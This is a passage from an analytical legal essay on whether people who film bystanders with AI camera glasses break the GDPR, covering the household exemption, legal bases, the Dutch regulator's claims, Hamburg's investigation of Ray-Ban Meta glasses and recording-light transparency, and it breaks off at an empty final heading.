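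EenVandaag reported a roughly similar view from the privacy lawyer Vonne Laan, who said that wearers may film for personal use but may not publish recognisable images of others or share them with, for example, the manufacturer. She also said that one may not *zomaar* ("just like that") film in public with such glasses. The second statement sounds stricter on its own, but the two are compatible if the conditions concern what happens to the images afterwards.

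The AP may instead believe that filming strangers in public is never strictly personal. The exemption it mentioned would then cover only filming family and friends, and only until the wearer posts the video. This reading would make the text consistent with the title, since "almost always prohibited" would make sense for filming anyone else. But it would go well beyond the AP's 2022 answer, in which public space mattered when someone filmed it for security, and it would also apply to phones. The AP would probably have announced such a broad rule more clearly.

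### One clip in four stages

An example makes the differences clearer. Suppose a wearer films a friend's birthday in a café. The camera is still running when the party walks out onto the market square, where it records about twenty recognisable strangers.

The part of the clip showing the birthday inside the café should be exempt on almost any reading, because the wearer is filming friends at a private celebration to remember it. Even Hamburg's strict conclusion did not cover close friends and family. This part would still fail a literal version of the Ryneš test, because a café is open to the public and there may be people at the next table. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, describes the exempt setting as a private family context, for instance at home or on one's own property, which does not quite cover a café. It would be odd, though, if a birthday lost its private character because it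 was held in a café instead of at home.

The exemption also depends on why someone is filming. If the café owner films with the glasses for an advertisement, the activity is commercial and the exemption does not apply, even if everyone at the table is a friend.

**Keeping the market square clip private** The wearer goes home with the whole clip and shows it to nobody. This is the stage on which the authorities disagree, and the AP's claim about filming depends on it. The table compares how they and Noerr would treat the twenty strangers at this stage and the two later ones. Some entries apply a general statement to this example.

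| | Kept for oneself | Sent to a group chat | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Possibly exempt in the text, "almost always prohibited" in the title | Unclear | GDPR applies |
| UODO (Poland) | GDPR does not apply | GDPR may apply | GDPR may apply |
| IMY (Sweden) | Filming usually permitted | GDPR applies if the audience is wide | GDPR applies |
| CNPD (Luxembourg) | GDPR likely to apply | GDPR likely to apply | GDPR applies |
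| Noerr | Exempt if such filming is socially accepted | Exempt unless this amounts to publishing | GDPR applies |

Poland's authority, UODO, gives the plainest answer. It writes that recording someone's face or voice is processing, but that the GDPR does not apply to people who do this for their own use. The same guide advises wearers not to record people in public who have neither agreed nor been properly informed, and to avoid filming "just in case". This advice is consistent with the exemption, because a regulator can ask people to behave better than the law requires. The Swedish authority likewise tells wearers that filming in public is usually permitted, but advises them not to use the glasses where filming with a phone would feel wrong.

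This is a large part of the difference with the AP. The three authorities ask much the same of wearers, but the AP expressed it as a prohibition. Someone who films the market for a private album would be breaking the law according to the AP's title, but inconsiderate at worst according to the Polish and Swedish guidance.

Luxembourg's authority supports the claim in the AP's title. CNPD writes that the exemption holds only while recordings remain strictly within the private sphere. Its examples of use that goes beyond a personal context include filming passers-by in public, employees or customers. In such cases the GDPR is "likely" to apply, and a member of the public who films could then have serious difficulty demonstrating a legal basis. CNPD also compares the glasses with a conventional CCTV system, so it is unsurprising that it relies on reasoning like that in Ryneš. It does not explain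 why a passer-by in a holiday video is more like a customer filmed by a shop camera than like a stranger in the background of a phone picture.

Noerr cites the Swedish guidance, along with guidance from France, Austria and Latvia, to argue that Germany risks becoming an outlier. According to Noerr, the Latvian authority says that recording in public with smart glasses is not prohibited. But the authorities are not simply divided between Germany and everyone else. In its own table, the firm lists France as considering the glasses subject to the GDPR in principle, and it leaves out Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

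On 13 October, three weeks after the AP's warning, the EDPB adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), which confirms that the GDPR does not apply to a wearer engaged in a purely personal or household activity. Its two examples are sharing a photo or video only with a family member or friend, and using the glasses for personal translation in a private context. The exemption does not apply to public posts or to professional, political or other non-personal use. The EDPB adds that authorities must interpret the exemption narrowly and case by case, citing Ryneš.

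The market clip falls between these examples. If the wearer may show it to a friend, keeping it should also be allowed, but the EDPB did not specify who appears in the photo that the wearer in its example shares. It may have meant a photo of a relative. For that example, the EDPB cites its 2020 guidelines, which include the tourist example. This citation is probably the best evidence that the board still regards a short private recording with strangers in the background as exempt. That is awkward for the AP, which is a member of the board.

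The wearer now sends the clip to a group chat with the eight friends who were at the party. Lindqvist and Buivids do not settle this case, because eight named friends are not an indefinite number of people. The EDPB's example refers to "a family member or a friend only". The board probably did not mean that sharing with a second friend ends the exemption, although the singular could be read strictly that way.

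The AP's position is unclear because accounts of the September text differ. Sharing the clip in the chat would bring it under the GDPR according to ANP, but would presumably still count as private according to Netkwesties. UODO leans towards the stricter version, since it says that passing recordings on to other people may take a wearer outside the exemption.

The group's size and openness should matter more than whether it is a chat. A neighbourhood group with several hundred members and an invitation link that anyone can use is much more like a website than a conversation, because the wearer does not know who is in it or who will join later. Any of the eight friends in the small chat could also forward the clip, but it would be harsh to treat the wearer as having published it because a friend might do so.

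In 2020, a Dutch judge in Gelderland took that risk into account when ordering a grandmother to remove photos of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest after their mother objected. The judge did not accept that the exemption applied, because it was unclear how the grandmother had protected her Facebook account and the judge could not rule out that the photos would spread to third parties. The case shows that a close relationship with the people pictured helps little when the audience is uncertain. A wearer who relies on the exemption for a video of strangers should at least be able to say who can see it.

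If the wearer posts the same clip on a public account, the exemption no longer covers it. The AP, the EDPB, the other authorities and Noerr essentially agree on this, and the Lindqvist and Buivids judgments leave little doubt. This applies even if the wearer has only 40 followers, as long as anyone else can open the page. An account restricted to a few friends is a harder case, because recital 18 mentions social networking as something that can be private.

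Filming and posting a clip are separate acts of processing, so posting it does not clearly settle the status of the earlier filming. A wearer who films for a private album and decides a week later to post the clip can argue that only the posting needed a legal basis. Someone who livestreams publicly, or films a market for a public channel from the start, cannot make that argument because the recording was never part of a purely personal activity.

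### Whether "almost always" survives

Taken literally, the AP's September wording, "filming others", is too broad, because it includes the friend with the birthday cake and the children, partners and friends people film all the time. The claim is more plausible for the "bystanders" in the November version, if that means strangers in public.

If filming strangers only for oneself is exempt, the claim that filming is almost always prohibited does not hold. It could be true only if wearers published nearly every clip in which a stranger appears, or filmed for work or some other purpose that is not private. There seem to be no figures on this, but it would be surprising, since most people have many videos on their phones that they never publish.

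The AP could defend the phrase by openly adopting the Luxembourg reading. It would have respectable support, because the Court interprets the exemption narrowly, refused to apply it to a man who kept his recordings to himself, and has repeated its formula about public space in a case that did not involve cameras. But people who film a busy street with their phones for a family album would then also need a legal basis.

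The authority could also argue that wearers keep little of the footage from AI camera glasses to themselves, since some of it goes to a vendor. That argument raises a separate question about who is responsible for which part of the processing, and it does not apply to a clip that stays on the wearer's phone.

Under current case law, a short clip of a market square that the wearer keeps at home is more likely than not exempt from the GDPR, so "almost always" is too strong for that kind of filming. The claim is much easier to defend for wearers who publish what they film, record strangers systematically or single them out. Without the exemption, these wearers need a legal basis, and the twenty people on the square have not consented.

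## Whether a wearer can have a legal basis for filming strangers

A wearer without the strangers' consent could still have a legal basis for filming them, because consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6 and a wearer needs only one. The GDPR might apply to the clip of the market square because the wearer posted it, or because a court reads the household exemption as narrowly as Luxembourg's authority does. The wearer would then need one of the other five bases to cover all twenty strangers.

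### Four legal bases that rarely fit

A contract can be a legal basis only for filming the people who are party to it. A photographer who wears the glasses at a wedding may need to film the couple to do the job they hired her for, but she has no contract with the people walking past the church. A legal obligation has to come from legislation, and no Dutch law orders private individuals to film the street. A public task also needs a basis in law, which a man who films cyclists running red lights because he thinks the police do too little does not have, even if his filming is useful to his neighbourhood.

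Vital interests is the legal basis that comes closest to fitting a real use of camera glasses. If someone collapses and a wearer streams pictures to an emergency doctor, the filming may help save a life. This basis applies only during the emergency, and it covers very little of what people do with the glasses.

That leaves consent and legitimate interests. Quell mentioned only consent, which makes the law sound stricter than it is, because a controller who can rely on legitimate interests does not need anyone's permission.

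### Consent on a busy square

Article 4 of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove that a person consented, and the person may withdraw consent at any time. The UAVG, the Dutch act that implements the GDPR, requires a parent or guardian to consent for a child under 16.

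The wearer in the market square does not meet most of these conditions. Informed consent requires people to know at least who is filming and why, and a passer-by who sees a stranger in glasses knows neither. A stallholder who smiles at the camera may have agreed to appear in a holiday video, but has not specifically consented to a public post. If two of the twenty strangers are 14-year-olds, the wearer needs their parents' consent.

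According to PPC Land, Hamburg's data protection authority suggested that wearers announce the recording aloud or wear a visible sign, and make sure people understand that their images may go to Meta's AI. These steps would help inform people but would not by themselves produce consent. Someone who reads the sign and keeps walking has not consented, because silence and inactivity are not consent under recital 32 of the GDPR. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices likewise state that merely walking into a marked area is not consent.

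The wearer also needs everyone's consent before the camera starts. Suppose twenty people are in view, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all twenty agree is then 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. Even if they all agree, someone who has not consented can walk into the frame a moment later.

The AP has faced the same difficulty with cameras in advertising billboards, for which it also said that consent is "almost always" necessary. Security Management reports that the AP suggested an app or a QR code. A company could then film only the people who scanned the code and agreed. This is awkward even for a billboard, because its camera presumably has to capture people before the company can know whether they scanned the code. It would be harder with glasses, because a billboard stays in one place and has room for a notice, while the people in front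 of a wearer change whenever she turns her head.

Consent works as a legal basis for filming an interviewee or a small group that the wearer can speak to beforehand, such as eight people on a guided tour. It doesn't work for crowds or for anyone who would refuse.

### The three steps of legitimate interests

The Court of Justice reads Article 6(1)(f) as setting three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests or rights of the people filmed must not override it.

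The first step is fairly easy to meet. The interest must be lawful and must exist at the time, not just hypothetically. Necessity is stricter, since the controller must have no less intrusive way to achieve the aim about as effectively. The balancing depends largely on what people can reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are and who will see them. Children's interests weigh more heavily.

A wearer who films a crowded shopping street in Utrecht and posts the video publicly to entertain people has a lawful interest, which freedom of expression supports. Necessity is harder to show, because viewers can see the street without being able to recognise passers-by. She could film early in the morning, aim above the crowd or blur faces before posting. Blurring doesn't undo the original recording, but it removes most of the harm.

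If she posts the faces unblurred, the balance probably tips against her as well. People on a shopping street expect others to see them for a few seconds, and may expect to appear in the background of someone's photo, but they don't expect to be in a public video that anyone can pause, copy and search. Some will want to keep their whereabouts private, for instance because they called in sick or are hiding from a former partner. People can hardly object if they don't know she is filming.

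How she films also matters. Luxembourg's authority, CNPD, explains that the courts there distinguish photographs that target someone, which require consent, from those that capture a general atmosphere, for which it is usually enough to inform people. The distinction comes from image rights, a separate branch of law, but it is also useful in the balancing. A wide shot with blurred faces has a reasonable chance of passing all three steps, while a lingering close-up of one woman's face has almost none.

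Suppose another wearer at a crossing sees a car hit a cyclist and starts recording. The Court of Justice considered a similar interest in *Rīgas satiksme* (C-13/16, 2017). A taxi passenger in Riga opened the door and scraped a passing trolleybus, and the transport company wanted the passenger's details from the police so that it could sue. The Court accepted that wanting someone's data to claim damages is a legitimate interest. The wearer has suffered no damage, but Article 6 also covers the interests of third parties, in this case the cyclist.

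Recording the positions of the vehicles, the traffic light and the number plate is probably necessary, because the cars will move within minutes and witnesses remember badly. Walking up to the cyclist for a close-up of her face is harder to justify. The driver would no doubt prefer that nobody had filmed, but a wish to avoid liability carries little weight in the balancing of interests. Bystanders appear briefly, and few people will see the footage if the wearer gives it only to the cyclist, the police or an insurer. If he posts it online with the driver's name, he needs a new justification, because gathering evidence does not justify posting it.

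A wearer who keeps the camera running on every journey in case of an accident has a weaker case, because he records thousands of people for an event that may never occur. In a 2018 dashcam case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that permanent recording without a specific reason broke data protection law, partly because a camera can overwrite its footage at short intervals and save it only after a collision. The court still allowed the footage as evidence. Camera glasses that overwrote their footage unless there was a collision would be easier to defend than glasses that store the whole day.

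The AP accepts legitimate interests as a basis for filming people who have not agreed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Camera surveillance for organizations* (2025) says this is often the basis for cameras that protect property and staff, provided that the surveillance is necessary. A shop that films its customers to prevent theft can therefore pass the legitimate interests test, which the Utrecht video probably fails. The shop's camera may well record more people, but the shop has a stronger reason for filming them and doesn't put the footage on the internet.

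### What Hamburg's investigators found

Hamburg's authority has published a much fuller analysis of camera glasses than the AP has. Its 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, dated 10 September 2026, combines a technical investigation with a legal assessment. The investigators examined the first-generation Wayfarer model from 2023 and also commented on its successor's recording light.

According to PPC Land, the investigators took the glasses apart and found a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera, five microphones, two speakers, a Qualcomm processor designed for AI and 32 gigabytes of storage. The memory chip, made by the Chinese company BIWIN, had no accessible contact points and did not fit standard adapters, so the investigators could not read it to find out what data the glasses keep.

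To trace the data, the investigators ran the Meta AI app on an Android phone and intercepted its traffic. Most of the communication with Meta's servers was encrypted. They could decrypt one channel, which carried mainly information about the wearer: diagnostic data such as the phone's model, its operating system and a persistent identifier, sent each time the app synchronised. They could not tell from this traffic how many pictures of bystanders reached Meta, because any such pictures would have been in the traffic they could not decrypt. They also used Meta's tools in March and April 2026 to request the data the company had logged.

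The app's local database had tables with names such as "face" and "face_group", which suggests that Meta had prepared to recognise and group faces. The tables were empty, and the investigators could not confirm that facial recognition was active. EFF and the magazine WIRED had reported in June that someone could manually trigger facial recognition software to identify people the glasses had captured before. Meta changed the software later that month. PPC Land thinks the investigators' finding probably differs from the June report because Hamburg tested a fixed version, which seems plausible. If so, an update can change what a wearer's glasses do to bystanders.

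Some results were favourable to Meta. The assistant's activation phrase worked almost only when the wearer said it, and similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis" rarely triggered it by mistake. Most recordings of bystanders therefore probably result from something the wearer did on purpose, which fits the authority's view that the wearer is a controller.

The authority examined consent and legitimate interests as legal bases for three uses of the glasses: taking photos and videos, using the AI assistant, and posting on social media. It interprets "identifiable person" broadly. Distinctive clothing or a name badge can be enough to identify someone, and so can mentioning them by name to the assistant, even if the camera isn't used.

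The authority found that wearers can rarely obtain valid consent, for much the same reasons as on the market square. It found that the balancing favours the bystander in the large majority of everyday situations, because the glasses can record covertly. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarised the conclusion as being that wearers will "generally" not be allowed to record people outside their close family and friends. (The authority also found that Meta will usually lack a legal basis for training its AI on such recordings.)

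Hamburg's reasoning helps explain why the same clip might be lawful when filmed with a phone and unlawful when filmed with glasses. The legal bases are the same, but the balance of interests can differ. When someone holds up a phone, people can turn away, object or ask what the filming is for, and the Hamburg authority contrasted the glasses with this kind of visible photography. Secrecy affects this balance, though it doesn't obviously affect the household exemption.

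If the balance of interests goes against wearers because they film covertly, a wearer who films openly has a stronger case. The authority accepted this when it made an exception for wearers who take their own steps to make people aware of the filming. The same reasoning seems to count equally against someone who films discreetly with a phone at chest height. Hamburg's finding is strongest for wearers who tell no one they are filming, which is presumably how most people use the glasses.

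As a German state authority, Hamburg cannot bind the AP or a Dutch court, but it worked through the steps that the AP left out in September and reached nearly the same result. Its wording, "generally not allowed", is close enough to "almost always prohibited" that Hamburg's reasoning is probably the best available defence of the AP's phrase.

### The AP's record on legitimate interests

A Dutch court might nevertheless want to see the AP's own reasoning, because the AP has been too strict about this legal basis before.

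In 2018, the Dutch tennis association KNLTB sold its members' data to two sponsors, a sports shop and a lottery operator. The AP fined it €525,000, reasoning that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises it as worth protecting, and that simply wanting to earn money does not qualify. The association appealed, and the Amsterdam district court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

The Court disagreed with the AP in October 2024 (C-621/22). It held that an interest does not have to be laid down in law, as long as it is lawful, and that a commercial interest can be legitimate. In the foreword to the AP's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), its board acknowledged that the authority, too, is sometimes corrected. The board added that the EDPB had since published guidance and that the AP was considering whether more was needed.

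The judgment makes the first step easier for wearers. The woman filming in Utrecht does not fail automatically because her channel earns money from advertising, and she does not need a law that recognises the enjoyment of watching street videos. Under its old view, the AP could have rejected her interest without looking further, and the conclusion "almost always prohibited" would have followed quite easily for anyone filming for fun or profit.

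The ruling left the other two steps, necessity and balancing, unchanged, and the Court was strict about them. It said the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their data passed on. It also said it mattered whether members could expect their tennis club's association to sell their details to a lottery. Passers-by are in a weaker position than those members in one respect, because they have no relationship with the wearer and often never find out that someone filmed them. The ruling therefore helps wearers defend their motives, but gives them little help with the other two steps.

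An older Dutch case concerned filming. VoetbalTV recorded amateur football matches with cameras at the clubs and put them online, and in 2020 the AP fined it €575,000. There too, the AP had argued that the company's interest was purely commercial. The district court annulled the fine, and in 2022 the Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, rejected the AP's appeal. The Council found that VoetbalTV also had other interests, such as letting people watch and analyse matches, and that the AP should have properly examined the other two steps, necessity and the balance of interests, before calling the filming unlawful. The Council did not say that anyone may film amateur footballers.

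On the AP's old view, an advertiser whose billboards scan faces could hardly rely on anything but consent, because its interest is commercial. Since the KNLTB judgment, that reason is no longer enough. The AP can still reach the same result by arguing that an advertiser does not need to scan people's faces to sell things to them, and that people waiting for a tram do not expect it. But the result now depends on the facts of each case, which makes "almost always" harder to state in advance.

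The AP also tends to state a strict rule first and the exceptions later. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, during the 2023–2024 session, a minister cited the AP's main rule that home cameras may film only the owner's property, not the pavement or parking spaces. Yet in 2025 the AP told the public that part of the road may be in view if there is no other way. Someone who read only the main rule would think many lawful doorbell cameras are illegal. The September statement may follow the same pattern, with "almost always" in the title and the exceptions further down.

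This record matters most for clips that the wearer keeps. If the AP persuaded a court that the GDPR covers a private holiday video of the market square, the wearer could still rely on legitimate interests. The balance would favour the wearer much more than it does for the Utrecht video, because nobody else sees the images and the strangers suffer little or no harm. Hamburg would answer that the filming was still covert. Even so, a narrow household exemption does not automatically make such a clip unlawful for lack of a legal basis. "Almost always" is much easier to defend for footage that anyone can watch and in which strangers can recognise themselves.

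### Why hospitals, courts, churches and party meetings are different

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which include data about health, religious belief, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Anyone who processes such data needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Legitimate interests are not among those exceptions, so a wearer whose interests clearly outweigh those of the person filmed can still break the law.

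For private wearers, the relevant exceptions are mostly explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and legal claims. The legal claims exception helps the man at the crossing if his video shows the cyclist's broken leg, because she may need the video to claim damages.

The AP named hospitals, courts, religious buildings and political party meetings because the location can reveal something about the person filmed. A picture of a woman at a bus stop shows little more than her appearance, but one taken in the waiting room of an oncology ward suggests that she has cancer.

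The four places differ somewhat in law. According to Netkwesties' summary, the AP counted legal data among the types with extra protection, but Article 9 does not list them. Article 10 has separate rules for data about criminal convictions and offences, which cover the defendant in a theft case. Neither article covers a couple waiting for a divorce hearing. The AP's advice makes sense for them too, but their protection comes from the ordinary balancing of interests.

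It is also debatable whether filming in such a place always involves special category data. The woman in the waiting room might be a nurse, or be collecting her father. The Court of Justice takes a broad view, holding that data can fall under Article 9 even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. In *Lindqvist*, a mention of a colleague's injured foot counted as health data. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines take a narrower view of images. Under them, a video of someone in a wheelchair does not in itself contain special category data, and neither does footage from a camera that happens to cover a church. Article 9 applies if someone uses the footage to work out people's health or beliefs. Even when Article 9 doesn't apply, the controller must balance the interests with particular care.

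AI camera glasses make the question more pressing because the assistant is designed to draw conclusions from images. A tourist who films the ceiling of a mosque may capture a few worshippers without stating anything about their religion. If he asks the assistant what the people in front of him are doing, it may answer that they are praying, which is a statement about the beliefs of identifiable people. In September the AP mentioned people being "analysed" as well as filmed, which suggests it had something like this in mind.

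A candidate speaking at a political party meeting has made her political opinions public, but someone in the back row who came out of curiosity has probably not done so by sitting there. A clip of him applauding could cause him trouble at work. A wearer who wants to film the speech would do best to point the camera at the stage.

### What "almost" leaves open

Wearers who film in self-defence, after an accident or with everyone's agreement can have a legal basis. People who need the glasses to find their way may also have one. PPC Land reports that Hamburg considered navigation, recognising objects and taking part in social life to be possible legitimate interests of visually impaired users, which can outweigh a bystander's interests in individual cases. Bystanders may also recognise such users by a cane, a guide dog's harness or an armband. The authority did not want to turn this into a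 general rule, because the justification depends on how the glasses are used. A blind man who asks what is written on a door has a strong case for photographing the people next to it, but his blindness does little to justify posting a video of them.

Footage in which nobody is identifiable needs no legal basis. The AP accepted this for billboards that record only outlines. Much the same applies to a wearer who films a canal from a bridge when the only people in view are tiny figures on the far quay. With a 12-megapixel camera and software that can enlarge details, however, people have to be quite far away to be unidentifiable.

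The largest exception is for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. The GDPR leaves the details to national law, and the Dutch rules are in Article 43 of the UAVG. That article exempts processing done exclusively for journalism, or for these forms of expression, from large parts of the GDPR, including the duty to inform people, their rights to access and erasure, and the chapter that gives the AP its supervisory powers. The bans on processing special category and criminal data also do not apply where the journalist or artist needs such data.

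Article 6 still applies despite the exception in Article 43, so a reporter who films with camera glasses needs a legal basis, usually legitimate interests. A court will weigh freedom of expression against the privacy of the people in the report. The exception removes the AP's second obstacle, the duty to inform people, but the first, the need for a legal basis, remains in a milder form.

A wearer doesn't need a press card to use the journalistic exemption. The Court of Justice has defined journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, so the video Buivids filmed in a police station might qualify. But the Court added that not everything people post online is journalism.

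Netkwesties recounts that the Dutch satirist Roel Maalderink used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film Meta's own staff outside its Amsterdam office and posted the video on Instagram and Facebook. Meta removed it, and it then became a hit on YouTube. Because Maalderink had published the video, the household exemption did not apply. But the video was satire about a product under public debate, and the people in it worked for the company behind that product, so he could probably rely on both Article 43 and legitimate interests. An individual receptionist might still have a fair complaint about appearing in close-up.

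EenVandaag reports several cases in recent years of men secretly filming women in the street. These men use the same device and may reach as large an audience, but they would struggle to explain what their videos contribute to public debate. If one of them called himself a street journalist, a court would have to look at what he filmed and why, and would most likely conclude that the exception does not cover him.

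## Why a recording light does not inform bystanders enough

A wearer who has a legal basis for filming strangers must still tell them they are being filmed. In the news report *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*, a European Commission spokesperson said that recording people "must be clearly communicated and must have a legal basis", unless it is purely personal. Vendors rely mainly on the recording light to inform bystanders. According to Dagblad010, the AP considers the light insufficient for this.

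### What a wearer has to tell people

Article 13 of the GDPR lists what a controller must tell the people whose data it collects. The woman who films a shopping street in Utrecht for her public video channel would have to give her name and contact details, the purpose of the video, her legal basis and the particular interest behind it. She would also have to say who will receive the footage, whether it will leave the EU, how long she will keep it, and what rights people have, including the right to complain to the AP. She must give people all this information at the moment she records them. Reading it aloud might take a minute, and most passers-by are in the frame for only a few seconds.

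The light shows only that the camera is on. The information Article 13 requires does not include this, presumably because anyone who receives the rest will already know it. Article 12, which covers how the information must be given, allows standardised icons, but only in combination with the information itself.

The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices allow controllers to give notice in two layers. A sign gives the most important points, such as who is filming, why, and anything likely to surprise people, like the footage going to another company. The rest can be on a website. A shop can use a sticker on its door as the sign.

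A wearer who does not inform bystanders can also lose the legal basis for filming. In Mousse (C-394/23, 2025), a French association objected that the rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought a ticket. The Court of Justice held, among other things, that the company could not rely on legitimate interests if it had not told customers, when collecting their data, which interest it was pursuing. Hardly any wearer tells bystanders this. On a strict reading of the judgment, such a wearer could not rely on legitimate interests even if the filming easily passed the balancing test.

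### The ticket inspectors in Stockholm

Until recently, a wearer could argue that filming passers-by fell under Article 14 rather than Article 13. Article 13 applies to data that a controller collects from the person concerned, while Article 14 applies to data from elsewhere. Passers-by don't hand anything over, so one could say that a camera does not collect data "from" them. This reading would help someone who filmed a crowd, because Article 14 gives the controller up to a month to inform people and waives this duty if informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

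The Court of Justice rejected it on 18 December 2025, in a case (C-422/24) about Stockholm's public transport company, SL. SL had given its ticket inspectors body cameras to deter threats and violence and to help establish who had to pay a penalty fare. The cameras recorded continuously and soon erased the footage unless an inspector pressed a button to keep it. In 2021, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, fined SL 16 million kronor, 4 million of it for not informing passengers properly. An appeal court cancelled that part of the fine because it thought Article 13 did not apply. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice which article applied.

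The Court applied Article 13. It held that a controller collects data from people when it observes them with a camera, even if they do not knowingly provide data or do anything at all. It added that under Article 14 passengers might learn nothing at the time of the recording, which would make hidden surveillance possible. The Court accepted a layered notice, with the main points on a warning sign.

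The same reasoning applies when the camera is on a wearer's face instead of an inspector's chest. A wearer to whom the GDPR applies must inform people while filming and cannot use the excuse that there were too many of them. This is stricter than the Court's position in Ryneš, where it mentioned the old directive's version of the disproportionate effort exception as a way to take a homeowner's interests into account.

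The Court did not rule on whether a light is enough, because nobody asked it to, and the household exemption did not come up either. SL could also comply fairly easily, because its inspectors work for a known employer in vehicles and stations where it can put up signs, while a private person filming on a shopping street has nowhere to put one.

Article 41 of the Dutch UAVG lets a controller set aside the duty to inform people where this is necessary and proportionate, for example to detect crime or to protect other people's rights. A woman who records an assault with her glasses does not have to tell the attacker who she is first.

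A wearer may film strangers for private use and decide a week later to post the clip. If the household exemption covered the filming, she did not have to inform them at the time. The GDPR applies once she decides to post, but by then the strangers are gone. The Court has not dealt with this situation. IMY says that people who share videos with a wide audience must inform the person "that you are filming them", which only someone who already plans to share can do. The safest course for everyone else is to blur the faces before posting.

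### Lights that people miss and lights that say too little

A recording light can fail to inform bystanders because they do not see it or because it tells them too little. The AP's September statement, as the press reported it, does not clearly separate these two problems. Dagblad010 put the remark about the light just after the point that bystanders can hardly tell whether someone is looking or filming, which suggests that the light is hard to notice. Netkwesties' summary put the remark after the rule that people must know what happens to their data, which suggests that the light tells them too little.

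Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, writes that the recording light on camera glasses can be hard to see in some conditions and from some angles, and that people nearby may not know such glasses exist. It adds that "in any case" the mere presence of a light does not guarantee compliance with Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR, which implies that even a light everyone notices would not be enough.

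CNPD also notes that the light does not always show every function in use, so people may wrongly take an unlit light to mean that the glasses are collecting nothing. Sound is a particular problem. The EDPB warns that advanced microphones can pick up background conversations that the wearer is not part of. Two people talking behind the wearer on a train cannot see a light on the front of the frame.

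In November, the AP had test results to support the complaint about visibility, and it based its demands to developers on them. According to Leudal.nieuws.nl, it wanted bystanders to see clearly when someone films them, and it wanted the light to be hard to hide while the glasses keep recording. It also said that users must know where their data go, who processes them and for what purpose, but it did not ask developers to pass this on to bystanders. A vendor could therefore meet all the AP's demands about the light and still sell glasses whose light does not give bystanders the information Article 13 requires.

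### Brighter lights, sounds and tamper detection

The EDPB's October statement made more detailed proposals. According to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), the board wants indicators visible in many lighting conditions, sounds such as a shutter click, voice activation so that people nearby hear the command, smartphone alerts, and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. These signals should be difficult or impossible for wearers to disable, and the glasses should not record when the indicator is covered. Only one of the six models the AP tested met that last condition.

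The board noted in its footnotes that people with visual impairments may not see an LED and that others could mistake a white one for a reflection or sun glare. Most models the AP tested had white lights. A different colour would be a cheap improvement, especially if all vendors chose the same one. B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026) reports that the EDPB wants industry-wide standards and campaigns to teach people what the glasses look like. There is a precedent in Japan and South Korea, where industry standards have long made phones play a shutter sound that owners cannot easily switch off.

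Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*, points out that the board's statement is preliminary and does not bind any company. The board said that vendors should not rely on wearers to meet the vendors' own duties, but also that a wearer who is a controller must comply with all GDPR obligations, "notably transparency". Rijo therefore goes somewhat too far when he describes the statement as placing the burden of informing bystanders on companies rather than on wearers.

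Meta has responded by protecting the existing light from tampering. SmarterArticles reports that Meta designed the glasses to stop recording when someone covers the light with tape, and that a hobbyist got around this by changing the hardware. In October 2025, the technology site 404 Media reported that he charged $60 to modify a pair so that the light stayed off while everything else worked. Meta said it was cracking down on such services. Its July 2026 measure addresses this kind of modification by disabling the camera after tampering.

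That measure is useful against people who pay to film in secret, probably the group bystanders fear most. Even when it works, it ensures only that the light is on. It does not make the light easier to see in bright sunlight or give bystanders any more information about the recording.

According to PYMNTS, EssilorLuxottica has responded to criticism more generally by saying it is working with authorities to "safeguard privacy and set new industry standards", and Meta referred questions to that statement. If the standards cover only brightness and tampering, they will at best make the recording light easier to see.

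### Whether the glasses could say who is filming and why

Better hardware can make a recording light hard to miss, but bystanders still cannot learn from it who is filming them or why. A vendor that wants its glasses to provide that information has to add a way to communicate it in words.

The EDPB's smartphone alerts are the most promising candidate. Suppose the glasses sent a short message to every phone within ten metres whenever the camera started, saying that someone nearby was filming for a public video channel and linking to details. In principle, the details could include everything Article 13 requires. The message and the linked details would form a layered notice, much like the shop's sticker and web page.

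However, SmarterArticles describes the alerts as opt-in, so they would miss people who had not signed up, young children and anyone whose phone was off. Netkwesties mentions two free apps, Nearby Glasses and ZuckOff, that already use Bluetooth signals to find camera glasses, but raises the concern that they could benefit the glasses' vendors. People would have to install an app to avoid being filmed, and those who didn't might seem to be at fault. That would shift the duty to passers-by, although Article 13 requires the controller to inform them.

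Telling bystanders the wearer's name is harder. The privacy group NOYB, cited by PYMNTS, says bystanders often have no way to identify who is filming them, and without a name they can hardly ask for access or erasure. But if glasses broadcast their owner's name and contact details, a woman wearing them on a night train would reveal hers to every stranger in the carriage. The vendor could instead forward messages to her without revealing her identity. This would give bystanders a practical way to object and might be the best compromise available, but under Article 13 the controller must provide their identity as well as contact details.

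The glasses also cannot detect why someone is filming, so the wearer would have to choose a purpose before recording. Most people would presumably keep the vendor's default.

Speaking to people is much simpler. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the Norwegian and French authorities advise wearers to tell people nearby when they are recording, and that the EDPB also considers it relevant to inform others explicitly. On a guided tour with eight people, the wearer can say who she is, what the video is for and where she will post it, and give them a link to the rest of the information. On a busy shopping street, she cannot do this for everyone who walks past, and no lamp or app currently on sale does it for her. Better design can therefore reduce the objection about content in crowds, but probably not remove it.

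### A phone gives no notice either

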